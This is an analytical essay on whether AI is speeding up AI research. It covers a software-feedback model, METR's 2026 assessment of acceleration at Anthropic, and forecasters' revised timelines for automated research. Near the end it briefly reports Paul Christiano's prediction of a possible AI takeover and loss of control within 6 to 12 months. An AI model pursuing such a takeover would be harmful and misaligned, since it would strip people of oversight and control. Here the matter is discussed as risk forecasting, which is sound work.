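| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 0.79 | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At an *r* of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 29 months, so the model stops applying at some point before then. At an *r* of 0.7, progress slows even though research is fully automated.

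Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds people or chips. In this simple model, that happens whenever *r* is above 1.

### Why a horizon doubling is not a software doubling

METR's doubling time can't be used directly in this model, because horizons also grow as companies train on more chips, which the model holds fixed. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while the computing power used in training has grown at least fourfold. Together they increase effective compute by a factor of about 12 a year, or 3.6 doublings. METR's original trend has only 1.7 horizon doublings a year, so each one took about two doublings of effective compute, and more than half of that growth came from chips.

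It is also unknown how much a longer horizon increases research effort. Doubling an agent's horizon from two minutes to four gave an AI company almost no extra research, while doubling it from one week to two might let the agent take over whole projects. So a constant doubling time doesn't imply that *r* is 1, and a shrinking doubling time doesn't imply that *r* is above 1.

### Estimates of *r*

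Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, each doubling of effort has produced one doubling of efficiency, so *r* is 1. This is their rough estimate, and it is also the threshold between accelerating and fading progress.

It could easily be wrong in either direction. The table shows what each estimate of efficiency growth they list implies for *r* if research effort triples every year.

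| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents already make up much of the effort, total effort is growing faster than threefold. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, *r* would be only about 0.7.

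All these estimates are also based mostly on data from years when people did the research. They predict what AI systems would achieve as researchers only if extra AI effort runs into diminishing returns at the same rate as extra human effort did.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

The simple model assumes that software twice as good yields twice as much research. But researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company suddenly had 100 times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting for results.

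How much this slows progress depends on how far extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose research effort grows with the cube root of labor, so that doubling the labor adds 26%. One third is a plausible exponent because, by one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, and a company that spends efficiently spends more on the inputs that contribute more. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/3) times as long as the last. At an *r* of 1.5 that is 1.26, compared with 0.79 in the simple model, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 3.

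A good reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If small experiments reliably predict what will happen in a large model, researchers can run more useful experiments as software improves, and the simple model is roughly right. But if researchers have to test their ideas at the largest scale their chips allow, each test still occupies most of the chips.

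Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which could mean that many improvements help only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the company gets more chips. They also offer another explanation, which is that developers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might find methods that don't need more chips.

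Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labor and experiments can replace each other, using changes in their relative cost, but their results were inconclusive. A company could settle much of this question by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

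Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop is slower because it requires building data centers. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall, so a year of rapid progress doesn't show that the loop will continue. If two parts of training each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power, a 1.8-fold improvement. However efficient that part becomes, the total improvement stays below twofold until AI can improve the other part as well.

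### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae, METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. TheZvi lists the data METR could see, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount, merged code and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

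METR's main result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

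METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and contributes little on its own, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. A company can evidently speed up a great deal before it has automated research. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

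The effect on software research may be larger than a factor of 1.9. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If software efficiency was tripling and training compute quadrupling each year, software would have supplied a little under half of past progress. With training compute still growing at the same rate, software would have to improve about three times as fast to raise the overall pace 1.9-fold, or about twice as fast to raise it by the lower figure of 1.4.

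#### Staff estimates and merged code

Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These polls are weak evidence, but they may be consistent with the company's pace having doubled. If research effort grows with the cube root of labor, making everyone 12 times as productive raises effort only 2.3-fold.

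Other indirect measures have similar problems. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate these gains. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the question behind an earlier fourfold estimate and how long people spent answering it.

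Kwa (2026) used the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under every economic model Kwa tried, this implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old code and no wordier, which is doubtful because AI can easily produce long code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

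#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to TheZvi. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's tentative finding that no major bottleneck will hold back progress over the next 12 months.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies also go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team was not unanimous, and METR acknowledges that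 much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the company's report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for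 automated research. The agreement between the two estimates makes a large error by METR less likely, but both use Anthropic's data and would share any flaw in that data.

### Spending and catching up

The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Anthropic certainly had more money to spend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the company's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a year.

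Spending and AI assistance overlap, however. When a company pays to run thousands of coding agents, an economist can rightly count the cost as an input, and METR can rightly count the result as help from AI. Takeoff speed depends on whether the gains would continue if spending stopped growing. Gains from better agents might continue, but gains from hiring more people or buying more data would not keep increasing.

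The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models fits Naam's view that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. But catching up should get harder as a company approaches the leaders, and Anthropic's unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, continued the steeper trend. Outsiders don't know how those models compare with other companies' best unreleased models.

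Part of the acceleration probably comes from catching up and from the unusually slow progress that METR suspects in earlier years. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.3. That is still substantial, but it is a much smaller step toward a takeoff than the headline figure would be.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

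Even a true doubling of the pace of research by AI wouldn't necessarily lead to a takeoff. If later models help no more than current ones, progress continues at the new pace. For a takeoff, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to calculate whether this was happening. In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

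*r* × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of capability used here, each doubling of effective compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave engineers no help and Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then increase research effort by a little under 50%, short of the 100% needed for the loop to sustain itself. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

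The true gain was probably below 9% per point. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic employees' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research also depends on more than labor. If research effort grows with the cube root of labor, a fourfold gain in labor raises effort by only about 3% per point, far below the 15% threshold.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have contributed more than earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of the last 4 would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold even though the average is not.

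The threshold also depends on *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But combined with fourfold growth in training compute, that estimate implies that the index should rise by about 24 points a year, while Epoch has measured about 14. A tripling of efficiency fits much better, implying a rise of about 16.

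METR's finding is compatible with this calculation because METR measured a company that was still adding staff and chips, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating without such additions. Their productivity figure also predates the strongest models that METR examined. METR's results make it more likely that the gain per point has risen since then, but they don't show that it has reached 15%. Cunningham and his co-author Whitfill both work at METR, so the two analyses don't come from opposing groups.

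Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could get rapidly better at optimizing training software, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at choosing research directions or doing messy work elsewhere. System cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, already show some of this unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. The AECI is also biased toward tasks that are easy to check. A narrow acceleration could still become broad, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn new skills from very little data.

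### What horizon data add

METR's chart can't yet confirm or refute the acceleration at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, as they have since 2023, Anthropic's best model would have reached about 7 hours in February 2026. If horizons had grown 1.9 times as fast, it would have reached about 10 hours. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to distinguish between the two growth rates.

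The two rates imply horizons of about 29 and 142 hours by October 2026. That difference would be easy to see with suitable tasks, but both horizons are longer than TH1.1 can measure reliably.

Some forecasters fill the gap by converting index scores into horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the index increase from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 horizon doublings, which gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. This estimate assumes that horizons still rise with the index at the old rate, so it isn't separate evidence that progress has sped up.

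METR could learn more about takeoff speed by combining horizon data with measurements of how much research gets done. A company could randomly give some research teams an agent with twice the horizon of the agent other teams use, keep staff and computing power the same, and compare the results after a few months. This would help estimate how much research effort increases as AI gets more capable, which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence about.

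## Which forecasters changed their expectations, and what moved them

In 2025, several prominent forecasters pushed back their expected dates for automated AI research, even though time horizons kept growing. In 2026, they moved the dates earlier. METR's horizon trend was a main reason only in the spring of 2026. In November 2026, the forecasters reacted mostly to METR's investigation at Anthropic.

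The table lists the main revisions. TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland measures takeoff from the arrival of the automated coder, so a date for any later milestone depends on both when the coder arrives and how fast takeoff proceeds.

| Date | Forecaster | Subject of the forecast | Before | After | Timelines or takeoff |
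|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2027 | 2028 | Timelines |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Full automation of coding | – | 3 to 5 years later | Timelines |
| March 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | over 100 hours | Timelines |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 | Timelines |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | early 2032 | mid-2030 | Timelines |
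| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | TED-AI | – | about 1.5 years earlier | Both |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated coder | – | slightly earlier | Timelines |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Progress after the automated coder | – | somewhat slower | Takeoff |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | likely in 2027 | Both |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 | 2027 | Both |

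### The dates behind *AI 2027*

The forecasters had nearly finished writing the AI 2027 scenario when METR published its chart, so the chart can't have been the source of the scenario's date. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2027 when they began writing to 2028 when the scenario came out, mostly for reasons other than the chart, which left him slightly relieved.

Another member of the team thought the right reaction depended on a person's earlier estimate. Someone who gave human-level AI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower that estimate a little, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it. He kept his own estimate at 20% to 25%. A doubling time of seven months was slower than Kokotajlo had feared but faster than most people expected.

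One of the timelines models that Lifland and Jurkovic published with the scenario did use the trend, and new data soon seemed to support their faster version of it. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that the horizons of OpenAI's newest models lay on the curve the team had predicted, above METR's seven-month line. That spring, Kokotajlo wrote that the summer would show whether the trend had sped up, and that he would shorten his timelines if it had.

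### Later dates while horizons kept growing

He lengthened his timeline instead. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him at the end of December as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his prediction was now "around 2030". But *sorenj's Shortform* pointed out that although the second half of 2025 felt slower than the scenario, the time horizon METR measured was still close to the scenario's prediction.

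The AI Futures Project's December model gave later dates largely because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in the time horizon contributed only a little. The forecasters had hardly any data on the research speed-up until METR went into Anthropic the following year.

News reports made the change look bigger than it was. The Independent described a delay of about three years, with autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and described a delay of about four years. These reports compared the new model's output with dates from the old model or the scenario, but the forecasters' own medians were already later than 2027. The forecasters published a correction in January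 2026, summarized by Longterm Wiki, that shows their medians shifting gradually. They also switched the default settings on the model's web page from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, became less confident in early dates for AGI after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it hadn't happened. He considered it unlikely that agents would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Even if they did, he thought full automation of AI research probably wouldn't follow before 2028.

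That was a reasonable reading of the data at the time, but it looks less reliable now. METR's fast trend reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in spring 2028 if extended from Claude Opus 4.6, and in late 2027 if extended from Claude Mythos Preview.

Greenblatt also saw a case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, since another year of regular growth made extrapolating the trend more reasonable. He gave this less weight than the lack of a surprise in 2025. A steady trend can reduce the chance of both very early and very late dates, so a forecaster can take it seriously without moving their median much. Greenblatt now thought that automation before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of what Anthropic calls powerful AI by early 2027 at about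 6%.

Other people moved their forecasts later for reasons that time horizons don't measure. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many had pushed back their dates during 2025 as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he added that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. An agent can have a long time horizon on self-contained software tasks and still perform unevenly.

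### The spring of 2026

METR released its TH1.1 task set in January, and the faster time-horizon growth it showed affected several forecasts within weeks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* said the current rate suggests a median of three years until human-level AI, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. If growth does slow that soon, a forecast based only on time horizons should probably be longer than three years.

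Cotra's revision is the clearest case of horizon data changing a forecast, because she was forecasting the horizon itself. On 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Five weeks into the year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

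Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 32 hours by the end of December. To reach 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every 3.3 months, which is close to the rate METR had measured since 2024.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and 4 of them reliably. Outside METR's tests, agents had written, imperfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. METR can't yet tell whether her new forecast is right, because its estimates above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

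*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* also questions what such long horizons mean. Several people can't easily share the fixing of one bug, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well, and they nearly always divide projects that take years. If long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, then agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might be able to handle software projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others doing the parts. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But if it works for many projects, the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo required for an automated coder is too long.

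The AI Futures Project revised its dates at the start of April, this time mainly because of the horizon trend. Three of the four main reasons it gave were the switch to TH1.1, METR's results for new models, and a shorter estimate of the doubling time, which Lifland now put at 4.5 months and Kokotajlo at 4. The fourth was Kokotajlo's lower required horizon. The AI Futures Project still called the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

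Some of this revision came from new tasks rather than better models, since TH1.1 shows faster growth than TH1 even for the same models. The new tasks may well be the better measure, but a forecaster who had used them from the start would have had less to revise in April.

The forecasters also had supporting evidence from outside METR. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to some AI company researchers they respected, who kept predicting automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. They also estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028.

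Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, which it later passed.

April's revision barely changed the expected takeoff speed. The medians for TED-AI moved about 1.5 years earlier, roughly as far as those for the automated coder, so the expected time between the two milestones stayed about the same. Kokotajlo adjusted his settings to make takeoff slightly faster, a change the project described as minor.

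In 2026, Greenblatt also came to expect faster progress, mainly because agents did far better than he had expected on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected 50% horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but he later estimated that they were about 20 times as long. Redwood Research adds that horizons on randomly chosen work at AI companies seemed to be only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, with no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Naam later found a much larger gap at 80% success.

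Forecasts can change without new evidence. One reader of the AI Futures Project's April post first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After more careful thought, he put himself close to Lifland, with an earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for TED-AI. He said his views weren't very stable. Another reader gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by about mid-2028. Shifts of a few months in any one person's forecast may therefore mean little.

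### Slightly earlier dates and a slower takeoff in August

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now gave coding uplift more weight than time horizons, which in April they had called the best single piece of evidence. They had also raised their estimate of the pace of events to 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027, but he moved his forecast only one month earlier as a result.

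Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%.

The forecasters also made their dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they hadn't been clear whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. Small differences between the April and August dates may therefore partly reflect this clarification.

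The update changed forecast takeoff speed more than timelines. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In his own forecast, Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. He capped takeoffs at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

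Lifland's new settings had the opposite effect. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led him to expect AI's research taste to improve faster. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in preliminary results on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. None of these changes to forecasts of takeoff speed came from time-horizon data.

### The revisions of November 2026

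The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They name METR's report as the biggest of several reasons for the revision.

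From METR's figures, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. The new estimate puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027* on AI's contribution to the pace of research, the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario in the spring.

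They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in six ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
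| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of the five simpler methods extends METR's horizon trend. The AI Futures Model still uses the trend as one of three ways to set the requirements for an automated coder, but its date moves to February 2027 because of the speed-up at Anthropic. Most of this revision could have happened without METR's horizon chart.

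The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from simulations that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and they haven't settled on an explanation for the model's failure. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The other methods give fairly similar dates, but several of them rely on information from Anthropic, including its employees' opinions of their own productivity. An error in that information could make several of the dates too early at once. But the extrapolations of research taste, staff productivity and automated tasks leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late.

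How far a forecaster should have moved depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate of AI's contribution from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3. According to TheZvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. A factor of 1.7 would be well above that range, while about 1.3 would be at the top of it and give him little reason to revise his forecast.

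Greenblatt's estimate of labor productivity shows how large the surprise was. In the spring he thought AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive, while the staff reported a fourfold gain. Todd writes that the AI Futures team's estimate was similar to Greenblatt's. If research effort grows with the cube root of labor, a 1.6-fold gain speeds research up by only 17%. Staff would have to be almost five times as productive to speed research up 1.7-fold through labor alone.

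The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also published new predictions after METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes TheZvi, summarizes them as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The predictions are more about takeoff speed and loss of control than any one milestone. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz gives no earlier figure for Christiano, so it is unclear how much his expectations changed.

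### Forecasters who moved less

Mowshowitz made only minor changes in November. He had already made his major revisions, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures forecasters do, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

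He therefore thinks that many of the November revisions were months overdue, and worries that some people have now overcorrected. The timing partly supports him. If Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5, METR's figure was a modest increase for anyone who believed the company. But companies have reasons to make their AI sound impressive, and many forecasters had waited for an outside check. METR provided one, although Anthropic supplied the data.

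FutureSearch, which contributed its own estimates to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters did. It still defended a slower view in October 2025, in an article that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The article quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the bottleneck was "Actually making it work". FutureSearch had from the start allowed more time than the others for work with poor feedback, so longer horizons on METR's well-specified tasks gave it little reason to change its forecast.

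Naam argues that the data from OpenAI and Google should move forecasts later, including the AI Futures Project's recent ones. His objection is strongest against the April revision, which followed the horizon trend closely. It applies less directly to the November revision, because agents that fail at many tasks can still make a supervised research team much faster. But METR's main measure of that acceleration also favors tasks that are easy to check. If agents at Anthropic are improving much more slowly on work that is harder to check, the 2027 dates are too early for the reason Naam gives.
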